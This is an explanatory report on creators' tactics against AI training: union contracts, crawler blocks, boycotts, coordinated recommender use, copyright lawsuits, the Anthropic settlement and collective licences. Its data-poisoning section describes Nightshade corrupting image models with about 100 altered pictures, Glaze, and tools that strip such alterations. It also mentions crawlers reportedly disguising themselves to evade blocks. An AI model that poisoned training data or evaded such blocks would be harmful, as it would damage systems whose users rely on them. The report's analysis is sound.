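The actors' 2023 contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's list of gains, a studio must get a performer's informed consent to create and use a replica, and must pay for it, even if the replica is built from existing material or the performer is dead. Performers can also refuse to let a producer prompt an AI system with their name and features to generate a face that viewers would recognise as theirs.

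Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, largely over AI. One issue was their past work, because a game company may hold years of voice recordings. In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA (2025) asked for protection against new AI uses "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered". The contract that members ratified in July 2025 requires disclosure and consent for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

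That last term addresses the risk that a company able to generate new lines from a performer's stored voice has less reason to settle when the performer stops work. Data strikers face a similar problem, since a developer with stored copies has less reason to worry about a deleted portfolio. The 2026 film and television agreement also bars producers from using a replica during a strike if they would need consent for that use and the performer could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

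The 2026 agreements also cover AI training in more detail. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The actors won a similar clause. Directors gained some transparency about such licences, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

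Suppose a studio licenses a 1990s comedy to an AI company. The actors' clause covers performances produced under the union's agreements, so the programme's age doesn't seem to matter. The studio must notify the union if the AI company is unaffiliated, pays for the licence and is training a system for public, commercial use. The clause doesn't apply if the studio trains its own model on the comedy or passes it to a sister company, or if a developer copies clips from the web without a licence. Even when the clause applies, the studio only has to meet the union and discuss payment, "if any".

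Writers and actors therefore have some say over future uses of old work, but they can't stop a licence or remove their work from a trained model. RedShark News (2026) judged the writers' new safeguards notably weaker than the actors'.

Neither union had to strike for the 2026 terms. Dalton (2026) wrote in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout by the actors never looked likely. The memory of the 2023 strikes probably helped, since the studios' top priority was a longer period without strikes. They proposed a four-year contract instead of the usual three, and according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile. The actors can't strike over AI until 2030.

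About 19 per cent of eligible members voted on the actors' contract, and more than 90 per cent of those who voted approved it. The contract covers everyone who works under it, including actors who didn't vote, so none of them can undercut the others by accepting worse terms. An illustrator who ignores a call to leave Instagram can still undercut those who leave. Artists employed by a studio could organise as the actors did, but self-employed artists have no employer to strike against.

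### Crawler blocks

A website owner can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or set the server to refuse them pages. She can do either alone in a few minutes if her web host allows it. But blocking only affects a model if a great many sites do it, and experiments with blocked text suggest that most of it has close substitutes.

Large publishers were quick to block AI crawlers. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14 per cent of the most popular group used robots.txt to bar at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of the rest.

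Individual artists were much less likely to use a block. The same researchers found 1,182 artists' websites through two American professional associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting companies, and most of those companies did not let artists change robots.txt. Only Squarespace had a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace (17 per cent) had turned it on.

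Liu and colleagues contrast this with a survey in which 75 per cent of 119 artists said they would probably adopt robots.txt. These were the respondents, out of 203, who had never heard of robots.txt and had just read a short explanation of it. Hingle (2026), in *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, gives the figure as the share of professional artists who want to block AI crawlers, which is too broad. The survey also covered different people from the Squarespace users, and people often don't do what they say they will.

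The gap probably still reflects a real obstacle. Of 38 respondents who had their own websites and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Squarespace told customers that with the block on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but didn't mention that crawlers could ignore the request. The paid version of Wix lets users edit robots.txt, but none of the artists in the sample who used that version had done so. The portfolio host Carbonmade blocked two AI crawlers by default, so every artist there had a block without doing anything.

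Blocking crawlers from a personal site doesn't protect pictures posted elsewhere. Hingle points out that a creator's opt-out doesn't carry over to social media, where the platform's settings and terms apply.

#### Which crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues tested which AI crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up two small websites that barred them and recording visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven obeyed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. ByteDance's crawler read the file but copied pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed when the researchers tested it directly.

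Smaller services did far worse. Of the 23 outside crawlers tested that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store, one consistently read and obeyed the file, and 20 never read it. These crawlers fetch pages at a user's request, so their visits may never lead to training, but an artist who wants nobody to feed her pictures to an AI system still has reason to object.

The large companies' good record may be incomplete, because the researchers recognised crawlers by their announced names and internet addresses and could have missed any that posed as ordinary visitors. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round blocks, which Perplexity disputed. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, reported that about 13 per cent of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second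 quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent at the end of 2024. Cloudflare and TollBit both sell services to sites worried about crawlers, but the trend they describe is plausible because a growing number of AI products fetch pages on demand.

#### Refusing or charging the crawler

A site's server can refuse to send pages to a crawler, so the block doesn't depend on the crawler's operator agreeing to stay away. In October 2024 about 14 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two crawler names linked to Anthropic. Cloudflare offers such blocking as a single switch, but only 5.7 per cent of the popular Cloudflare sites that Liu and colleagues could classify had turned it on.

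This method is a problem with Google and Apple because each uses the same crawler for search and AI. An illustrator who blocks Google's crawler completely may disappear from its search results. To stay in search but refuse training, she has to use the weaker block, robots.txt, in which Google and Apple recognise a separate name for AI use.

Cloudflare began testing paid crawling in July 2025. The site owner sets a price per page, and crawlers that don't pay are refused access. An illustrator who charged one cent a page would earn $120 a year if ten crawlers each paid for 100 pages a month. A publisher with millions of pages could earn much more if AI companies were willing to pay for them. Because the fee is charged per visit, a developer might pay for a picture once and train several models on it, unless the terms forbid it.

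Blocking crawlers may have helped large publishers reach licensing deals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. These publishers could offer to lift the block in return for a deal, though it may also have helped that they had large archives and could afford to sue. Stack Overflow also removed the restriction. Its owner made that decision, so the volunteers who had tried to withdraw their answers could not keep the block in place.

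### Data poisoning

In 2023, some fan-fiction writers attempted a crude form of data poisoning by publishing a flood of absurd stories. Software can now alter pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model. The best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a research group at the University of Chicago.

Glaze protects an individual artist's style by altering her pictures, so that a generator trained on them to imitate her should produce work that looks like another artist's. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself. If a developer trains on enough altered pictures of a subject, the model learns to connect the subject's name with something else, and a request for a dog may produce a cat.

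Artists can use Glaze without anyone else's help, which may explain its popularity. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 169 of the 203 artists had taken some action against AI, and 71 per cent of those 169 had used Glaze. The rate among artists generally is probably much lower, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and two of them had helped create Glaze.

Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to corrupt AI models trained on them, needs far fewer pictures than a data strike. Its developers reported in 2024 that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a model's response to a single prompt. A very large training set may have few pictures of any one subject, so a small number of misleading ones can matter. Withholding the same 100 pictures would usually have almost no effect, whereas altered pictures also counteract the unaltered ones the model trains on.

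#### How long the protection lasts

In their own tests, Glaze's developers reported success rates above 92 per cent under normal conditions and above 85 per cent against people trying to get round it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools against imitators using widely available software. They concluded from a study with human judges that an imitator could easily bypass all three. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a system that detected Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove much of the alteration.

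The tools can still be useful despite these results. A careless imitator may not bother to clean the pictures, and a developer collecting billions of them has to devote some resources to checking. The tools' makers have released improved versions and never promised permanent protection.

An illustrator has to choose her protection when she posts a picture, while imitators who download it can wait for a better way to remove that protection. Poisoning also does nothing about untreated pictures she posted earlier.

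#### Objections

Some poisoning is clearly lawful, but Data Leverage warns that it may still breach a platform's terms of service. An artist who alters her own drawings on her own website probably takes the least risk. The risk grows if she uploads misleading files to a shared collection whose users rely on them, or sets out to disable a particular company's system. The newsletter calls poisoning "ethically and legally complicated" and leaves it out of its advice to the public.

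The ethical defence of data poisoning is that nobody has a right to a clean copy of a picture they took without asking. A company that respects an artist's block never collects the altered picture, so the damage falls on companies that ignored the block. This argument is strongest when the artist has clearly refused training, and it weakens once fans repost the picture, because a university or a small developer might then collect it from someone who never objected. Poisoning can also harm people who use the model, although they took nothing from the artist. The harm is small if a model draws a dog badly, but it could be serious if a model that helps doctors gives a wrong answer.

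Poisoning is also harder to use in bargaining than a data strike, because a group on a data strike can promise to supply its work again if the company agrees to its terms. After spreading altered files, a group can stop making new ones but can't retrieve the old ones, and the company may doubt that later files are clean. The threat of poisoning could push a developer towards licensed collections, but it could also lead the developer to spend its money on better filters.

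### Giving data to a rival

Vincent and Hecht argue for conscious data contribution because a group too small to hurt a company with an enormous dataset by withholding data may still help a rival that has little data by contributing to it.

Suppose the large company has a million examples, including 10,000 controlled by a group of people, and its rival has a different 10,000. With b at 0.1 in the learning-curve formula, a strike that removed the group's examples would raise the large company's avoidable error by 0.1 per cent. If the group gave them to the rival instead, the rival's data would double and its avoidable error would fall by 6.7 per cent. With b at 0.3, the rise would be 0.3 per cent and the fall 18.8 per cent.

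Vincent and Hecht measured the effect in simulations by asking how much of the large company's advantage the small one could match:

share of the advantage matched = (small company − baseline) ÷ (large company − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of a very crude system. If that system is right 50 per cent of the time, the large company's system 100 per cent and the small company's 70 per cent, the small company has matched 20 points of the large company's 50-point advantage over the baseline, or 40 per cent. If a data strike also cuts the large company's score to 90 per cent, the small company's share rises to 20 points out of 40, or half.

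They retrained systems for four tasks on data from different shares of users, chosen at random. The picture and comment datasets didn't identify users, so for those tasks they sampled the data itself. The table gives the smallest share they tested that reached each level.

| Task | Half the advantage | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest posts | 5% | 10% | 20% |
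| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Sorting pictures into ten classes | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Spotting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Adding a data strike made little difference. When 30 per cent of users deleted their data from the large company as well as giving it to the small one, the share of the large company's advantage that the small one matched rose by at most five percentage points. When 50 per cent did so, the extra gain was largest for abusive comments, at nine points, and only three points for Pinterest posts.

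The personalised services worked well for people who had contributed data, but a new user got no benefit from other people's contributions until she supplied her own. Performance was also measured against fairly small datasets. Vincent and Hecht acknowledge that training a very large model may cost more than a new company can afford, in which case donated pictures won't help it compete.

An illustrator may also hesitate to give her drawings to a more considerate image generator because they would help it compete for her commissions. Supporting a company that asks permission may be worthwhile if she mainly objects to training without it, but a better rival makes her problem worse if she fears losing work to generated pictures. The large company also feels pressure only if its customers start to leave, which takes more than a smaller gap between the generators' test scores.

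### Switching chatbots and QuitGPT

Customers began switching AI services in early 2026, after disputes over AI companies' dealings with US public bodies. Data Leverage reported that a grassroots campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to boycott OpenAI, and that its organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. Use of Anthropic's Claude appeared to be surging, and the singer Katy Perry seemed to endorse the switch.

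The organisers' figure of 1.5 million doesn't show how many participants paid for ChatGPT, stopped using it or later returned. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 1.5 million would be less than 0.2 per cent of them, though a larger share of paying customers if most participants had subscriptions. Data Leverage calls the evidence noisy but describes a consistent pattern of people reacting to companies' decisions. It also reports that employees were pressing AI companies to justify themselves, and a company may care more about losing staff than about losing a small fraction of its users.

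Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving Instagram. Users can export their conversations, which are mostly text, and they don't lose friends or clients by switching. Data Leverage advises people to alternate between services so they can leave one quickly, and predicts that switching will become harder if companies build chatbots into social networks.

QuitGPT was primarily a boycott, since it threatened OpenAI's revenue. Participants also withheld data if OpenAI had been training on their conversations. Those who switched to Anthropic gave it data only if they let it train on their new conversations, and Data Leverage recommends refusing that permission by default. Someone who follows this advice moves her money to a rival and keeps her data from both companies. But the rival may be no better for a novelist angry about AI training, because it may have trained on her books too.

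### Coordinated use

People can also influence a system by coordinating how they use it. They usually aim to change what it recommends, so they need to affect only a small part of its behaviour.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated collective action by fans of a little-known musician, using a model that the music service Deezer had used to suggest songs. They trained the model on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists and assumed that the fans controlled some of them. Each fan added the same new song to one playlist and changed nothing else, so the playlists remained pleasant to listen to.

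The result depended on where fans put the song in their playlists. When they all put it in the same position, such as first or sixth, the model almost never recommended it. When they put it beside songs that few other people used, the model had little other evidence of what should come next. Groups controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, which could be as few as 60 playlists, then got their song recommended up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared the same number of times.

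The fans would need to know which songs were rare across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that public play counts for each song were a good substitute, even though they were years newer than the playlists. Using them, a group controlling 1 per cent of the data got more than 85 per cent of the effect it could achieve with full information. A group a tenth of that size got about half.

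Recommendations for other listeners stayed almost as good overall, and the new song took places from artists at every level of popularity, so no one musician lost much. However, the study did not include a test on a live service, where a company might detect the method and discount it. A star with a large fan base or one person with many playlists could also use it, and the unknown musician might then end up no better off.

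This approach gives a musician an audience, which a data strike would take away. But it gives her no control over whether anyone trains a model on her recordings, and it may not put pressure on the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar case, in which a service learns too little about a minority's tastes and offers everyone popular items. In the model, if enough people in the majority deliberately interact with a niche item, the service starts to recommend it to those who would like it.

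The researchers then trained book recommenders on data from the reading site Goodreads. They had 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers add books by ten neglected authors to their shelves. Recommendations improved for the readers who wanted those books, with little loss of overall accuracy. That is a far larger share of users than the music fans needed, but the book readers had a different aim, which was to correct what the service offered to a whole group.

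Such behaviour is already common. Of 100 people whom Fedorova and colleagues surveyed online, 32 had interacted with or avoided something to influence what other people saw. Many campaigns of this kind protest against platforms that seem to hide certain creators. Yet in the mathematical model, a successful campaign also benefits the platform, because its recommendations improve and people interact with more posts, giving it more chances to sell advertising.

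## Lawsuits, collective licences and lobbying

Of the tactics described so far, only labour strikes have produced contracts that bind a company, and strikes require an employer. Creators who want payment or a binding rule have therefore turned to courts, collecting societies and governments. An artist can use all three without taking her work offline, and a court can award money for copying that happened years ago.

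### American courts on training

Developers copy works when they assemble a training set, and American copyright law normally gives only the owner the right to copy a work. Developers argue that training is fair use. A judge decides this by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The purpose favours the developer if it is "transformative", meaning that the copy serves a different purpose from the original.

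Three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. But the company had downloaded millions of other books from pirate libraries. Alsup refused to excuse those downloads, because Anthropic could have bought the books or found them lawfully (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026).

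Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but with much less enthusiasm. He thought a model could harm writers by flooding the market with competing books even if it never copied a sentence, an argument known as market dilution. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

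The first appeals court to rule on the question decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractors turned thousands of headnotes into questions and compiled memos that matched each question with passages from judgments, graded from great to irrelevant. ROSS trained its search engine on about 25,000 of these memos. The finished system answered lawyers' questions only with extracts from public judgments.

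On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of the headnotes were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court looked beyond training to the product, which helped researchers find relevant law, as the headnotes did. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, and the court was not swayed by the fact that using headnotes was quicker.

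These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing that ROSS's system generated no text, copied fairly uncreative summaries and competed directly with their owner. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator could argue that it serves the same purpose as her pictures. The developer would answer that its users make new pictures for many purposes, most of them unrelated to her.

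Authors Alliance, an advocacy group for authors, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Protecting short factual summaries too readily may harm writers who need to restate facts and law, as well as AI companies.

The next large ruling should come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports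 that the US government is among those supporting fair use and that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Written arguments were complete by late November, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Appeals could add years. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the case, then lost its appeal five years later.

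### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling on the pirated books left Anthropic facing a trial over them. In late August 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about scams, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of how much of the money is paid out for each book.

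| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the three named authors | −$20,900,197 |
| Left for the owners of 440,490 claimed books | $1,377,538,692 |
| Each book | $3,127 |
| Author's half, if a publisher takes the other half | $1,564 |

The settlement covers 482,460 books, and copyright owners claimed 91 per cent of them. By default, publishers receive half the payment for a book if their contract with the author is still in force. Self-published authors and those who have recovered their rights receive all of it. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were covered, and Writer Beware estimated that this would bring the publisher about $21 million. Many authors resented publishers being paid for books that authors had written.

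The Anthropic settlement excluded books not registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which shut out many authors whose work Anthropic had also downloaded. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 per book.

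The money compensates owners for the pirated copies, so it does not set a price for training. Press reports often blur this distinction. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) says that Anthropic used the pirated copies to train its chatbot, but according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to its legal duties to preserve evidence, but it can keep its models. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one secondhand copy of each book and scanned it would owe the authors nothing.

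### How three authors could sue for everyone

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The judge must first agree that the claims are similar enough to decide together. Alsup did so in July 2025 and defined the class to include "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play", which brought in the publishers, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). The administrator then contacted nearly 595,000 potential members. They had until 9 February 2026 to leave the class and keep their own right to sue, and anyone who did nothing stayed in.

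That default gave three authors enormous leverage. American law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that a company deliberately infringes. Damages for the 482,460 books would have been between $362 million and $72 billion. If the three authors had sued only for themselves, Anthropic could easily have paid the maximum for every book they had written. The 13 authors who sued Meta had less leverage because Chhabria ruled on their claims before any class existed.

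A class action also avoids the problem that undermined the hypothetical strike by 10,000 illustrators, in which each did better by staying on the platform while others left. An author gains nothing by staying out of the class, since she bears none of the cost. The lawyers take their fees from the fund and usually get nothing if they lose. The three named authors each received $15,000 for the considerable time they gave up.

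An author who ignored the notices gave up her claim against Anthropic over any listed book and will probably receive no money for it unless a co-owner named her on a claim form. By some estimates, under a tenth of those eligible claim in most class actions, so the 91 per cent here is unusually high. The sums involved and the efforts of publishers and writers' organisations to find people probably helped.

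Lawsuits can address past use, whereas a strike begins only after the copying. A company remains liable for having copied a book even if it deletes the book from its servers. The settlement releases claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of listed books up to 25 August 2025. It does not cover text that Claude produces or anything Anthropic does later. Martínez-Olguín thought these limits were good for authors, and contrasted the settlement with a proposed one over Google's book scanning, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because it gave away future claims. Around 100 authors and publishers opted out to sue for more.

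The illustrator whose heron reached a dataset in 2022 would find it much harder than the novelists did to benefit from a class action. Lawyers could match the titles in the pirate libraries against a public register that lists many books, but her drawing may sit in a dataset under a string of numbers. If she never registered it, American law would limit her to her actual losses, which might be a few dollars, and few lawyers would take that case for a share of the proceeds. Many platforms' terms also make users give up the right to join a class action. Illustrators are not shut out altogether, and some filed a proposed class action against the makers of several image generators in January 2023.

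### European and British rulings

European courts don't apply fair use. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has refused in a suitable way. For work published online, that means a machine-readable refusal. A separate exception for research doesn't let owners refuse.

Two German courts have reached different results under these exceptions. In the GEMA case, the Munich court held that the exception did not excuse a model that had memorised song lyrics. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled against Robert Kneschke, a photographer who had objected to the nonprofit LAION including one of his pictures in a dataset. The terms of the website displaying the picture prohibited automated copying, but the court was not persuaded that software in 2021 could have understood a refusal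 written in ordinary language. The decisions do not necessarily conflict, because the Hamburg case was about collecting pictures, while the Munich case was about what a trained model contains.

For strikers in Europe, the Hamburg ruling makes technical blocks more useful than written statements. Crawlers may be legally bound by a robots.txt file but not by the notices that novelists print on copyright pages. An illustrator's legal right to refuse may therefore depend on whether the platform hosting her work opts out on her behalf.

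In the main British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright argument, that bringing the model into the country was like importing a pirated copy. The court found that the model was not a copy because it did not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its watermark, which the generator sometimes reproduced, and later obtained permission to appeal on the copyright question.

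The Munich and London courts therefore disagree about whether a model can contain a work, although a famous song lyric is far easier to extract from a model than one stock photograph. The GEMA case shows another way for a lawsuit to cover creators who take no action themselves. GEMA sued over well-known songs on behalf of their writers, who had entrusted their rights to it when they joined, and any of its songwriters could benefit from the precedent.

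### How a collective licence works

A collecting society can sell permission as well as sue for the lack of it. STIM, which manages the rights of about 100,000 Swedish songwriters, composers and music publishers, introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a start-up in Stockholm. The licence works like this:

1. Songwriters authorise STIM to manage their rights, so a developer can deal with one organisation instead of thousands of people.
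2. The developer agrees to STIM's terms and pays a fee when it starts training on the music.
3. Software from another company, Sureel, estimates which songs in the training data influenced each piece the service generates.
4. The developer pays STIM a share of the revenue that its service earns.
5. STIM passes the money on to the songwriters and publishers.

The attribution software is the weakest part of the scheme, because training mixes the influence of all the songs. A rough estimate may still be good enough to divide a pool of money. Collecting societies have long paid songwriters for music in bars and shops by sampling what those venues play.

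GEMA published a price for its AI licence in September 2024, asking for 30 per cent of the provider's net income and a further share when people use the generated music. A music service with a net income of €10 million would pay €3 million as the first part of the fee. That would be €30 each if GEMA divided it equally among 100,000 songwriters. Successful writers would get more and most would get less, because collecting societies usually pay according to use.

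A publisher can run a similar scheme for books. In November 2024 HarperCollins began asking authors of selected older titles to let a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, train AI on them for three years. The company would pay $5,000 per book, split equally between publisher and author. Authors could decline but not negotiate. Daniel Kibblesmith, a children's author, posted his $2,500 offer online and refused it.

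HarperCollins's price comes to about $830 a year for the author. That is a significant sum for an old book that sells a few dozen copies, but little to a writer who fears that the model will replace her. The total payment is larger than the author's half from the Anthropic settlement, and it covers permission to train on the book, which the settlement didn't include.

In the Nordic countries, the law may also extend a collecting society's licence to creators who are not members, provided the society represents enough people in the field and non-members can opt out. Developers then don't have to trace every owner. Creators who object to training itself may dislike this arrangement because silence counts as consent, as it does in the opt-outs they have protested against elsewhere.

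### Why a developer would pay

No developer needs to buy permission if it can use the work without any. The most it should be willing to pay can be written as:

highest price = cost of doing without the work + (chance of losing in court × damages)

The Norwegian experiments suggest that omitting fiction reduces a model's performance very little, so a developer would lose almost nothing by leaving out a novel it could buy in a shop. If the developer expects a 10 per cent chance of having to pay $3,000 for using the novel unlawfully, permission is worth about $300, and at 50 per cent it is worth $1,500. If a court has already decided that training on a purchased copy is fair use, permission is worth nothing and the developer only has to pay for the book.

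Lawsuits have supplied most of the pressure so far. The large record companies sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Each settlement came with a licence. GEMA sued OpenAI two months after publishing its licence price. The New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawler and then sued the company. No data strike by individual artists is known to have produced a collective licence.

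Withdrawal can still raise the price of work that a developer cannot get elsewhere. A reporter's unpublished archive or a specialist's test questions can be sold even where training is fair use, because fair use permits copying but doesn't oblige anyone to hand over a file. If Judge Stein rules for OpenAI, a picture already on the open web would be worth nothing in a training licence, and access to work kept off the open web may become the main thing that American creators can still sell.

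Licences also matter as evidence in court, because the fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the work's market. In *Memorandum Opinion*, which the Third Circuit later upheld, Bibas (2025) revised his own 2023 decision in the ROSS case and found for Thomson Reuters. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and held that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. The objection to counting them is that the argument is circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the use is unfair, so the lost fee can't be what makes it unfair.

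The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that robust licensing markets for training already exist and that harm to them counts. Every deal that a publisher or society signs makes this easier to argue. The circularity objection remains, but a judge may find it harder to dismiss a market in which companies are paying for licences.

### The British campaign

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. British law already allowed such copying for non-commercial research. Ministers described the wider exception as their preferred option and invited comments until 25 February 2025.

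Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, organised the best-known protest. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and The Clash, put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album of near-silent recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles form a sentence telling the government not to legalise music theft. The album reached number 38 in the British charts, according to Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*. On the last day of the consultation, newspapers including The Times, The Sun and The Mirror carried the same "Make It Fair" cover.

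The House of Lords then spent months trying to amend a data bill to make developers disclose what they had trained on. The government defeated these amendments in the Commons, but the Act that passed in June 2025 required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months. In December 2025 the government said that only 3 per cent of respondents to its online questionnaire supported its preferred option, while 88 per cent wanted to require developers to have a licence in every case.

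As the deadline approached in March 2026, Newton-Rex repeated the idea with *Don't Steal This Book*, an empty book in the names of 10,000 writers, including Kazuo Ishiguro. That month the government abandoned its preference but did not adopt a licensing rule, saying that it had no firm position and wanted to take the time to get the policy right. The law did not change, so commercial developers who train in Britain still need permission.

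The Copyright Alliance calls the campaigns "incredibly successful", but it lobbies for copyright owners and has an interest in showing that protest works. The plan also had little support, since creators thought it gave away too much and some technology companies thought an opt-out was too restrictive. Still, the government had publicly committed to the plan and dropped it after a year of organised opposition, without a court order requiring it to. The evidence that the campaign influenced the government is therefore stronger than the evidence that artists influenced Meta in 2026.

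The silent album looked like a strike, but the musicians kept their real recordings on streaming services and so avoided the losses a strike would bring. A protest by 1,000 people was enough because ministers respond to famous names and newspaper front pages, which make no difference to a training run. The victory prevented a new copyright exception but gave creators nothing new. A developer can still train abroad and offer the model in Britain, as the Getty case showed, and a later government could revive the plan.

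American campaigners have had less success. The Copyright Alliance says supporters have sent more than 8,600 letters through its campaign against unlicensed training and more than 650 emails through a joint campaign with the Graphic Artists Guild. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to license training data.

### The tactics side by side

| Tactic | People needed | Cost to participants | Reach over past use | Enforceable result | Best documented win |
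|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Most suppliers of a subject, or enough to embarrass a platform | Audience and sales | None on trained models | No, the company can change its terms again | Etsy's 2026 promise not to train copycat models |
| Labour strike | Most of an employer's workforce | Months of pay | Some say when studios license old work | Yes, a contract | Hollywood writers' limits on AI, 2023 |
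| Crawler block | One owner per site, many sites to affect a model | Little, unless search traffic falls | None | Sometimes in the EU, if a machine can read the refusal | Licences for some large publishers, which blocks may have helped |
| Data poisoning | One artist to shield a style, about 100 pictures to distort a subject | Time and some picture quality | None | No | None known |
| Giving data to a rival | 5 per cent of users to match half of a large company's advantage in simulations | Little, but it may strengthen a competitor | None | No | None outside simulations |
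| Boycott or switching services | Enough customers to reduce revenue | Little for chatbots, more for social networks | None | No | No known agreement over training |
| Coordinated use | From 60 playlists to 80 per cent of mainstream readers in simulations | Little | None | No | None outside simulations |
| Class action | A few named claimants with registered works | Years of waiting, and a share for the lawyers | Yes, through damages | Yes, a court judgment | Anthropic's $1.5 billion for pirated books |
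| Collective licence | Enough members to make one negotiation worthwhile | Some control over individual works | Only if the parties include it | Yes, a contract | STIM's licence for training on music, 2025 |
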